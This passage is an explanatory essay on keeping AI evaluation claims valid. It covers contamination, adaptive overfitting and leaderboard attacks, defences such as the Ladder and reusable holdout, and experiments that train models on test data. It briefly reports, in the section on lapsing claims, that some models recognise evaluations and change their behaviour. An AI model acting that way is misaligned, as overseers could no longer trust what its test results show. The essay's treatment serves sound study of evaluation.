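# Revalidating AI Evaluations as Models Change, and Public versus Private Tests

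## What an AI evaluation claims and how the claim can lapse

An AI evaluation tests an AI system to support a claim about what the system can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, companies consult them when they choose one, and governments use evaluations to judge whether a model could help someone carry out, for example, a cyberattack. Most of these models are large language models, which take in and produce text and run chatbots and software agents.

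The claim drawn from an AI evaluation is usually broader than the test itself. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 graduate-level science questions in March and it answers 80 correctly. In October a buyer reads that the model has graduate-level knowledge of science. By then the developer may have altered the model, the questions may have entered its training data, and the buyer may want it for work unlike an exam. The March result is still accurate for the model as tested, but it may not support the claim the buyer reads in October.

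### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluator makes several choices before making a claim about a model. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, starts with the purpose of the evaluation. Next comes the construct, which is the ability or tendency the evaluator wants to measure, and then the tasks, often called items.

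The model itself comes next, and it is hard to specify because different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. Then there is elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, computing time and tuning that bring out a model's full ability in a test. Evaluators often try many prompts before choosing one, and under the guidance they should do this on different items from those used for the final result.

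Scoring determines whether each response counts as a success, using an answer key, a program, a human judge or another language model. Aggregation combines the item scores into one number, and the method can change that number substantially. If a model solves any given problem on 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it scores 30% when the evaluator averages over attempts. It scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, when the evaluator allows five attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them works. Both scores are correct, but the 30% supports a claim about a user who takes the first answer, while the 83% supports a claim about a user who can check answers and try again.

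Test material can reach a language model at either of the two main stages of its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web, which may include public tests. In post-training, the developer refines the model with example conversations, human ratings and practice problems. Test questions can get into this material too, by accident or on purpose. Capability gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the expert assessment that Yoshua Bengio chairs.

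Contamination is the presence of a test's own questions or answers in a model's training data. Benchmark-targeted training instead uses material made to resemble a benchmark, without its actual items, so a search for copied questions would not find it.

### Validity belongs to the claim

The gap between scores and claims was a problem in educational testing long before it was one in AI. In 1995, the psychologist Samuel Messick set out what became a standard position in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. Validity, he wrote, is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of the meaning of its scores and of the actions people base on them. Messick called validity "an evolving property" because whether that meaning holds for other people and in other settings is an empirical question that is never fully settled. He also described a problem similar to contamination. Even when nothing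 is wrong with the piece chosen for a sight-reading exercise, a musician who has already practised it will get too high a score.

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) turned this view into a method. The evaluator writes out the argument that leads from test responses to the claim, including every assumption it needs, and then checks whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. Support for an interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using the score. For example, good evidence that a test measures knowledge of medicine is not yet evidence that a hospital should act on the score.

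Validity here means, following Kane, how well the evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score. On a rival account, validity is a feature of the instrument, such as a causal link between the ability and the score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) treats the two accounts as complementary, with the rival account describing what validity is and Kane's describing how anyone could come to know it. Kane's is more useful for claims that expire, because such claims lapse when their assumptions fail and his account makes those assumptions explicit.

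Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to machine-learning benchmarks with a compact formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measurement on a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference somebody wants to draw. Even the most modest inference, from a score on these questions to performance on further questions of the same kind, rests on assumptions. It is justified if the test data are independent of the model, drawn independently from one unchanging population, and plentiful, though weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. A claim about a whole ability, or a decision, requires further assumptions about whether the tasks represent the ability and whether the decision rule has bad side effects.

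Studies can each be sound without supporting a sound argument when combined. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well, and another that lawyers at a firm catch most errors in drafts from a product built on that model. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that the first result may not serve as a premise for the second, because the two concern different systems, tasks and conditions. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up content) on the basis of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

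### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the most basic of these inferences into statistical form in NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

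Go back to the model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, and suppose it always gives the same answer to the same question. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 80%. There is no margin of error, because the benchmark has no other questions. Its generalised accuracy is only an estimate. If the 100 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions:

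√(0.8 × 0.2) / √100 = 0.4 / 10 = 0.04

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so from roughly 72% to 88%.

Suppose a second model scores 85 on the same questions, getting 13 right that the first model missed and missing 8 that the first got right. It is five points better on this benchmark. Over the larger pool of questions, however, its lead has a standard error of about 4.6 points and an interval from about −4 to +14, so the second model might be worse there.

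Real language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so benchmark accuracy has some uncertainty too. Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty, but they cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only these 100 questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, illustrates how the balance between the two varies by task. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical statements are valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their results varied more between questions. Extra questions would therefore do more to tighten an estimate of generalised accuracy on the table problems, while extra runs would help relatively more on the logic problems.

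This arithmetic does not account for leaked questions. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions were in the training data, and the model gets all 20 right along with 60 of the other 80. The score is still 80%, but the model's accuracy on unseen questions is about 75%. The interval of 72% to 88% happens to include that figure. If the benchmark were a hundred times larger, with the same share of leaked questions, the interval would narrow to between 79.2% and 80.8%, which excludes it. Adding questions reduces chance error but leaves the bias from the leak unchanged, so the biased score looks more certain.

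### How a sound claim lapses

A lapsed claim has lost its support but is not necessarily false. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) distinguishes a dated observation, such as that a certain model scored 68% in September 2024, from a present-tense claim, such as "large language models achieve 68%", about a population that keeps changing. The present-tense claim can lose its support even if the experiment remains sound. Iacono checked 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days when the study appeared, and only three studies had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the studies for variety rather than at random, so the figures show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

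The most obvious way for a claim to lapse is for the model to change. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), language models chose how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, only one of the models was still available under its old identifier, and it favoured graduates of elite universities about four fifths as strongly as before.

A claim can also lapse through distribution shift, when the model stays the same but the cases it is used on differ from those it was tested on. In an example from Reynolds, a model that does well on legal questions with the relevant text attached may then be given research requests that require current law, live retrieval and a memo with citations.

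Test items can leak. Truong, Wang and colleagues recount in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that in 2023 GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

Developers can also optimise toward a test when nothing has leaked. They can use benchmark-targeted training or, without any special training data, build many versions of a model, score them all on the same test and keep the best. Some of the best version's lead will be luck with those particular questions. The resulting inflation of scores is called adaptive overfitting. Researchers spent years adapting image classifiers to earlier results on the ImageNet benchmark, so the later classifiers were not independent of the test under Freiesleben and Zezulka's first condition.

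A benchmark can become so easy that the best models all score near its ceiling and it no longer separates them, which is called saturation. The best methods now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, with about 99.87% accuracy. Those scores still support the claim that the methods can read digits, but not a claim about which method is better.

Finally, the model may recognise the test, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, its results don't show how it will behave in deployment. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report, states that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour to suit. Evaluators can check a model's written output for remarks about being tested, but the International Network cautions that the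 absence of such remarks does not rule out awareness.

These failures need different repairs. Rerunning the old test on the new version of a model addresses a change in the model, but not a leak, because the leaked questions will inflate the second score too. Fresh questions address a leak, but if they resemble the old ones, they won't detect a shift in the cases that users bring. An evaluation can have several of these failures at once.

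### Revalidation, qualification and privacy

Revalidation means checking that an evaluation still supports its claim. This takes more than running the evaluation on a new model. For example, running a saturated benchmark on this month's release produces a new score but doesn't show whether the benchmark still supports its claim.

How often evaluations should be revalidated is unsettled. *Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) proposes giving every score an expiry date, perhaps after weeks for ratings by crowd workers and months for a controlled study with human judges, with no limit for a mathematical proof. An expired score would count as "uncertain, not disproved". The paper gives no measurements of how fast scores decay, so these periods are guesses. Facchini prefers to tie revalidation to events instead of dates, with a new audit whenever the model changes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed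 format for reporting on evaluations, has a wider list of triggers to name in advance: shifts in performance, saturation, contamination, and changes to the model or the system around it. But an event can trigger revalidation only if somebody notices it, and a provider can change a model without telling its customers.

It is also unclear whether an official body could vouch for an AI evaluation. Medical regulators do this for some clinical measures through qualification, a formal finding by a recognised body that a measure can be relied on within a stated context of use. The context of use specifies which decision the measure will inform, for which systems and under which conditions. "Measures hacking ability" would be too vague. "Helps decide whether a model may go on general release without extra safeguards, when testers run it with these tools and this much computing time" comes closer.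 Following good-practice guidance does not amount to qualification. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. An evaluator who followed all of it would have a well-run evaluation but no formal finding that anyone may rely on it for a particular decision. Qualification is awkward for AI because the systems within the stated context keep changing after the body has made its finding.

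The usual remedy for leaks is secrecy. Anyone can read the content of a public test, meaning its questions, answers and scoring, while the owner of a private test withholds that content from model developers. Truong and colleagues argue that owners should hide the content but publish the test's design, meaning what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They compare this to the SAT, the American college admission exam, whose owner keeps live questions secret but publishes specifications and validation studies, though they concede that the analogy is loose. A private test can leak a little with each use, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the provider the questions, and the provider may log them. Perfect secrecy would keep the questions out of the training data and make imitations harder to write, but it would not make the questions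 resemble real work. A developer who sees a score after every attempt could also still pick a version that scored best by luck. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from reading the questions and judging for themselves whether the test is any good.

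## The mathematics of reusing a test

Adaptive overfitting can gradually make a test less valid even if nobody leaks a question, because every score contains a little information about the answers. There is a good mathematical theory of how much this can inflate scores.

### Models fixed in advance

Suppose a test has n questions drawn at random from a large pool, and a developer has k models, all of which existed before anyone saw a score. Each model's test score differs by chance from its true accuracy over the whole pool, which NIST calls generalised accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).

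With k models there are k chances of a miss. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), so it is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small number d and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − d, all k scores are within ε of the truth. With n = 1,000 and d = 0.05, ε is √(3.69/2,000), or about 4.3 points, for one model. It rises to √(8.29/2,000), or about 6.4 points, for a hundred models and to about 8.0 points for ten thousand. The error grows slowly because it depends on the number of models only through a logarithm.

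The bound covers a developer who scores 100 versions of a model and publishes the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 80% and they make their errors independently, the best one will score about 83%. The bound already allows for this inflation. Versions of one model usually miss many of the same questions, which makes the inflation smaller.

### When scores feed back into submissions

The bound fails once a developer uses earlier scores to build the next model, because that model then depends on the test questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses an attack that requires no skill to show how badly the bound can fail. Here is a slightly stronger version, on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions that the attacker never reads.

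1. Submit 100 answer sheets filled in by coin toss. They score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 points.
2. Flip every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so that a sheet with 49% becomes one with 51%. A sheet's average distance from 50% is 1.58 × √(2/π), or 1.26 points, so the sheets now average 51.26%.
3. On each question, take a majority vote of the 100 sheets and submit the result.

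Each sheet is now right on any given question with probability 0.5126. Of the 100 votes, about 51.26 are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is wrong only when the number of right votes falls more than 1.26 below its average, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the normal approximation, this happens about 40% of the time, so the final sheet scores about 60%. On new questions the attacker is still guessing at random, so the true accuracy is 50%. The ten-point gap is well outside the 6.4-point margin that would have covered a hundred models fixed in advance.

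The same calculation for k sheets and n questions gives a score of roughly

1/2 + (1/π)·√(k/n)

as long as k is well below n. Four times as many submissions give about twice the inflation. Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the sheets that score below half instead of flipping them, which would reach about 57% here, but it grows in the same way. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, set the two rates side by side: the error grows as √(log k / n) for models fixed in advance and as √(k/n) in the worst case when they are not. It doesn't take much feedback to get from one to the other. The first hundred sheets in the attack were all fixed in advance, and only the last submission used the scores.

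Rounding scores to whole percentages is a poor defence, because Blum and Hardt's theorem still holds if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is about three percentage points on this test.

The attack can also raise the score of a competitive model. Suppose a developer's model answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly and with high confidence, and narrows each of the other 200 to two answers. Guessing between the two gives a true accuracy of 90%. Running the attack on just those 200 questions, again with 100 submissions, would bring the score to about 94%, enough to overtake a rival whose true accuracy is 93%. Feldman and colleagues narrowed the options in this way when they attacked ImageNet, whose test had 50,000 images and 1,000 possible labels. Their best attack gained about three points from 5,000 submissions.

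That is a small gain for so much work, and Feldman and colleagues' theory partly explains it. When a question has m equally plausible answers, the number of submissions needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to m. Tests with free-form answers should therefore be harder to overfit than yes/no tests, unless the attacker can narrow down the answers first. Feldman and colleagues also doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would carry out such an elaborate attack by accident. In practice, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting across more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions.

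### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell competitors less. The organiser of a contest chooses a margin, say one point, and then follows a simple procedure:

1. Score each new submission privately.
2. If it beats the competitor's announced best by more than the margin, announce the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, announce the old best again.

This method is called the Ladder. A competitor who submits answers chosen by coin toss that happen to score 50.8% usually learns nothing new, and so can't tell whether to keep the answers or reverse them.

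The proof works by counting the submissions a competitor could end up making. With a margin of ten points, the announced best can rise only about ten times, however many submissions there are, and every other announcement is a repeat. There are therefore relatively few possible histories of announcements. Since a competitor's next submission depends on the announcements so far, there are also relatively few possible submissions, and the union bound can cover all of them. The resulting error is of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so the number of submissions, k, again appears only inside a logarithm.

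The guarantee is narrower than the one for fixed models. It ensures only that the announced best score is close to the true accuracy of the best submission so far, and doesn't cover the other submissions. This restriction makes the result possible because, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient procedure can accurately score many more than n² submissions when each may depend on earlier scores.

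The guarantee is also weak in absolute terms. With 1,000 questions, 100 submissions and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees with 95% confidence only that the announced best score is within about 33 points of the true one. With 10,000 submissions, the bound rises to about 38 points. That growth is slow, but neither bound is tight enough to help anyone choose a model. Reducing it to about three points takes a million questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) improved the rate somewhat, and showed that any further improvement would also mean progress on a more general problem that researchers had been unable to solve for years.

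The practical case for the Ladder rests more on how it performs. Blum and Hardt ran their attack on 4,000 simulated labels, using a version of the Ladder that adjusts its margin to the statistical noise in the comparison. Scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder changed the ranking only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence that the Ladder stops cheating comes from the simulation, because the Kaggle contest had shown little overfitting to begin with. The replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

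Competitors can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, each with its own announced best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest attaching a separate Ladder to each leaderboard position instead of each team, which removes the need to trust that everyone has only one account. The Ladder also has a drawback for honest competitors, who never learn of real improvements smaller than the margin.

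The Ladder may also help explain why ordinary contests hold up so well. Blum and Hardt point out that a researcher who uses the test only to check whether the latest model is well ahead of the previous best is in effect following the Ladder.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a remedy that gives feedback on every submission, at least for a while. The analyst has a training set, and the evaluator keeps a hidden "holdout" set from the same population. For each submission, the evaluator does the following:

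1. Compute the model's score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, return the training score. The threshold has a little random noise in it.
3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

As long as the analyst's models generalize to new data, the analyst learns only that results on the holdout set match those on the training set. Only cases where the two differ count against the budget.

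The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one member's data. It keeps the evaluator's answers nearly the same when any single holdout question is changed, so the analyst cannot tailor a model to individual questions. The number of submissions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

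Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 meaningless variables for each of 20,000 cases, gave each case a random label, and split the cases evenly between the training and holdout sets. The simulated analyst took an ordinary approach, selecting variables that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets and combining the 500 strongest into one classifier. On an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate, although no classifier could truly beat 50%. The reusable holdout gave the analyst an accurate estimate. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the label, and the analyst could still find a good classifier using the reusable holdout.

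As with the Ladder, the proof requires far more data than the experiments used. With the theorem's constants, guaranteeing answers within ten points on 100 submissions would take about 1.4 million holdout questions, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than the proof requires, and say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

It is less clear how to use the method for a language model, whose training data is not a random sample of exam questions. But the theorem doesn't need the comparison score to come from training data. A benchmark's owner could publish half of the questions, hide the other half, and return the public score whenever the two scores roughly agree. A model that had memorised the public half would do worse on the hidden half. Each such submission would use up some of the budget, but the owner would at least learn that something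 was wrong.

### What follows for private tests

This works without anyone reading the questions, so a private test that returns scores is also exposed. A language model's developer submits a model instead of an answer sheet, but the model could answer yes or no by applying an arbitrary fixed rule to the text of each question. A hundred such rules amount to a hundred random answer sheets, and a final model could apply all of them and take the vote. Feldman and colleagues note that such attacks are easy to carry out without access to the questions.

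So secrecy protects against contamination, but protecting against adaptive overfitting means limiting how much the scores reveal. A test owner who scores only a few developers' finished models, once each, is close to the safe case of models fixed in advance, while one who returns an exact score for every trial version is close to the unsafe case. Between these, the owner can cap the number of submissions, announce only clear improvements, or, as Kaggle does, keep a second hidden set for a single final score.

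Adding questions also helps, though slowly. An owner would need about 25,000 questions to hold the inflation from the majority-vote attack to two points over 100 submissions. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that when models depend on earlier test results, it can still be possible to infer true accuracy from a test score, but the margin of error may be much wider and the test has to be larger to compensate.

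Submissions are also easy to undercount. If 50 developers submit two models each and everyone can see the results, each developer can learn from all 100 scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) therefore treats all of a leaderboard's users as one analyst, whose next choice may depend on everything published so far. It extends the Ladder's notion of accuracy to leaderboards where users choose how to weight several metrics.

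### Whether developers would game the test

These bounds describe what a determined developer could do, while other models from economics and computer science predict what a developer would choose to do, given the rewards. Truong and colleagues use several of these models to argue for private test content, so it matters how well the models' assumptions fit AI evaluation.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies a jury that publishes a rule for accepting contestants, who can then pay to improve the score the jury sees. In one example, contestants have scores from 1 to 100 and deserve acceptance at 50 or more. Each extra point costs a third of a unit, and acceptance is worth one unit. If the jury sets the bar at 50, contestants at 48 and 49 will pay to reach it. If the jury sets the bar at 52, it accepts exactly the contestants who deserve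 it, because someone at 49 would have to spend as much as acceptance is worth. But the contestants at 50 and 51 must together spend one unit on points that make them no better qualified.

A random rule does better here. Suppose the jury accepts a score of 49 with probability 1/3, a score of 50 with probability 2/3, and anything higher with certainty. The effort needed to gain an extra point now equals the benefit, so nobody has a reason to make it. With one contestant at each score, the jury makes 2/3 of a mistake on average and nobody wastes any effort, so the total loss is 2/3 of a unit, compared with 1 under the firm bar. Braverman and Garg prove that, in general, the best trade-off requires some randomness. According to Truong and colleagues, the counterpart for AI is a hidden test set that changes, so that the same model could get different scores on different days.

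The analogy is imperfect. Drawing new questions adds noise to a score without changing its average, so if a developer's rewards rise steadily with the score, gaming is as rewarding as before. The noise helps only when the reward depends on a cutoff, such as taking first place or passing a safety threshold. The jury also has to keep its promise to randomize. Once nobody is buying points, the jury could judge more accurately by dropping the randomness and setting the bar at 50, and contestants who expect this will start buying again. Braverman and Garg suggest making the signal noisier instead, since this is easier to commit to. An evaluator who draws new questions each time would be doing something similar. They consider keeping the rule secret impractical because some information always leaks.

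A test can also be opaque about how much each part counts. Truong and colleagues summarise a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights. If a benchmark covered coding and medicine, and a coin toss decided which counted, a developer who worked only on coding would get everything or nothing, while one who divided the effort would be sure of a middling result. Hiding the weights can beat the best transparent scheme if the worker is risk-averse and knows more than the employer about which tasks come easily.

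The second condition seems to fit AI developers, who know their own models best. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) also finds that developers keep lasting advantages in particular categories, even as they improve most where they lag behind. Risk aversion is more doubtful. The developer at the top of a leaderboard gets most of the attention, so one in third place may prefer a gamble to a safe middling score. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models two labs competing for the top position. In its formula for weighting benchmark items, a term that can be negative replaces the term for a lab's risk aversion. An argument for hidden weights that assumes risk aversion may therefore not hold when developers compete for first place.

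The most important assumption is about how developers raise their scores. Braverman and Garg assume that raising a score never improves the contestant. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, makes a similar argument about contamination. It argues that if people value benchmark scores highly enough, developers have a reason not to keep test data out of training, whatever their intentions. Raman and colleagues assume instead that developers compete by investing in real capabilities. Their data come partly from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. A gain in that ranking could reflect investment in real capabilities or effort that only raises the score.

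If developers respond to a test by really improving their models, publishing it can work better than hiding it, because they can see which skills to work on instead of guessing and putting some of the work into the wrong ones. Truong and colleagues cite Bechavod and colleagues (2022) for this point, and also for the point that groups that share what they know can work out more of a hidden rule than outsiders can, and so improve more. They also cite Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who found that hiding a rule can make it less accurate, particularly when the evaluator doesn't know what people believe the rule to be. An evaluator may be in this position if developers build their models around a mistaken idea of a private benchmark.

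Real developers probably do both, often in the same training run. Practising on thousands of new mathematics problems may raise a model's mathematics score and also make it better at mathematics. This gives some support to Truong and colleagues' compromise of publishing a test's design and hiding its content, because developers can then see which skills count but cannot memorise the answers. But a good description of a test also lets people write convincing imitations of it, so how far the compromise works depends on whether training on those imitations improves the model or only its score.

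## Experiments that put test data into training

When a model does well on a public test, an outsider usually cannot tell whether it has the ability being tested, was trained on the questions, or was trained on similar ones. Researchers can separate these causes by training models themselves and controlling what goes into the training data. Some of their experiments also test the effect of training on imitations of the test questions.

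### Training directly on the test

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately cheated by training models on the questions and answers of HELM-lite, a collection of ten public tests. They used six small models, the largest with 220 million parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion. In one set-up, they trained each model on nine of the tests and then tested it on all ten.

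A model with 69 million parameters beat the leaderboard's best score on all nine tests it had trained on. It scored 88.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, while the leader in May 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. On the tenth test, a set of science questions it had not trained on, it scored 0%, while the leaderboard's best score was 97.2%.

Hasan and colleagues describe this as a deliberate worst case. A developer who did the same would be easy to catch with one unseen test. Accidental leaks are harder to judge because they mix a few copies of a test into an enormous amount of other text.

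### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of including copies of a test set in training data. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. The models then had to write out solutions to the same 5,000 problems.

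With 10 or fewer copies of the test in the training data, scores stayed close to those of a model trained without it. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the ceiling. At about 1.4 million tokens (word pieces) each, 100 copies made up a large share of the training data, about 2% of the 6.9 billion tokens used for the largest model. They would make up about 0.001% of a run of 15 trillion tokens, the size reportedly used for Llama 3.

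The jump is sharp partly because a model reciting a solution has to get every token right. If it produces the right next token 99% of the time, it completes a 300-token solution on only about 5% of attempts, but at 99.9% it succeeds on about 74%. Random variation in the output, which evaluators control with a setting called temperature, makes recitation harder still. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models that had seen 10 copies or fewer.

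The gains disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Scores fell to practically zero, even for models trained on 316 copies of the originals. But models trained without the test data also scored practically zero. Models this small cannot do competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from leaked solutions.

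Multiple-choice tests are much easier to contaminate, since the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than a few wrong ones. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven such benchmarks into training and kept 10,000 others out for comparison. Their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those that appeared four times in training, and 82% of those that appeared twelve times.

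### Forgetting, and remembering again

Those figures are for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Developers now often train for ten times as long or more, and Bordt and colleagues found that the extra text can erase the gain from leaked test data. A model with 124 million parameters gained 18 points from twelve copies when it trained on twice the standard amount of text, but had no detectable gain at fifteen times the standard amount. The researchers also inserted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, the model had lost 87% of that gain, leaving about two points.

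*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also saw the effect fade, but it remained statistically significant for questions that appeared 144 times. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) put translation tests into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A leak concentrated at one point in training caused scores to spike and then fall, while copies spread throughout training tended to leave the largest final score inflation. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so an accidental leak would probably be spread out as well.

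The effect of a leak on test scores can also fade and then return after post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks), into the training data of four models of up to 4 billion parameters. After 25 billion tokens of training, most of it following the leak, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained both on practice problems that contained no test items. In nearly every comparison, the contaminated model then scored two to four points higher than the clean one.

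Each of these gaps is small enough to be due to chance. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the margin of error on a difference between two models is between three and four points. The result is believable because it is consistent across models and tests. If it is right, a developer who checks for contamination only after pretraining may miss it.

The kind of post-training also mattered. When the models were trained to imitate worked solutions, the contaminated model's advantage grew only on the leaked tests. When they were trained by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, a smaller advantage also appeared on related tests that had not leaked.

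Heavier contamination may have a different effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when models had already trained on more than 10 copies of the MATH test set, further training to imitate MATH's practice solutions made them worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because it overwrote what they had memorised. If a test score falls after post-training, the test may therefore have leaked earlier.

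### From small models to commercial ones

These experiments measure how a known exposure to test data affects a model's score. They can show, for example, that four copies of a test are enough to inflate a score. Applying such a result to a commercial model requires knowing how often the test appeared in its training data and at what stage, which developers rarely publish.

It is also hard to extrapolate from small models to the largest ones. Bigger models gain more from a leak when the amount of training text is held fixed, which suggests that small models understate the problem. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, four copies of the test data raised the score of a 124-million-parameter model by 5 points and that of a 1.6-billion-parameter model by 20. In Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiment, the inflation reached about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one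 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation.

But the largest models also train on far more text, which has the opposite effect. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models lost the advantage from leaked test data more easily when they trained on extra clean text. Nobody knows which effect is stronger in frontier models. Kocyigit and colleagues' larger model is only a fiftieth of the size of the largest Llama 3.

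### Leaked questions and look-alikes

So far the damage has mostly been limited to the leaked questions, so fresh questions would expose it. A small experiment in *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a paper that introduces a tool for generating fresh tests, seems at first to confirm this. They trained a model with half a billion parameters until it had memorised 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on those questions, while GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model from OpenAI, scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, GPT-4o mini scored 81% and the smaller model scored 74%.

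With only 100 questions, a seven-point lead could easily be luck. The extra training raised the memoriser's score from 62.5% to 100% on the memorised questions and from 53% to 74% on the fresh ones, so more than half of the gain carried over to questions it had not been trained on. Apartsin and Aperstein attribute only 16 points to memorisation.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied this carry-over more carefully. They split several benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on one half of each, using either exact copies of the questions or rewritten versions of the same problems. A stronger model supplied the worked reasoning. They then tested Olmo 3 on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. Scores on the unused half measure the effect of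 benchmark-targeted training, because the model had trained on other questions from the same benchmark.

The table gives percentage accuracy on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, and MBPP, a programming test. The related benchmarks are True Detective, a set of detective puzzles, and HumanEval, another programming test.

| Benchmark | Extra training | Half used in training | Other half | Related benchmark |
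|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 (whole test) | 66.0 (whole test) | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Rewritten versions | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
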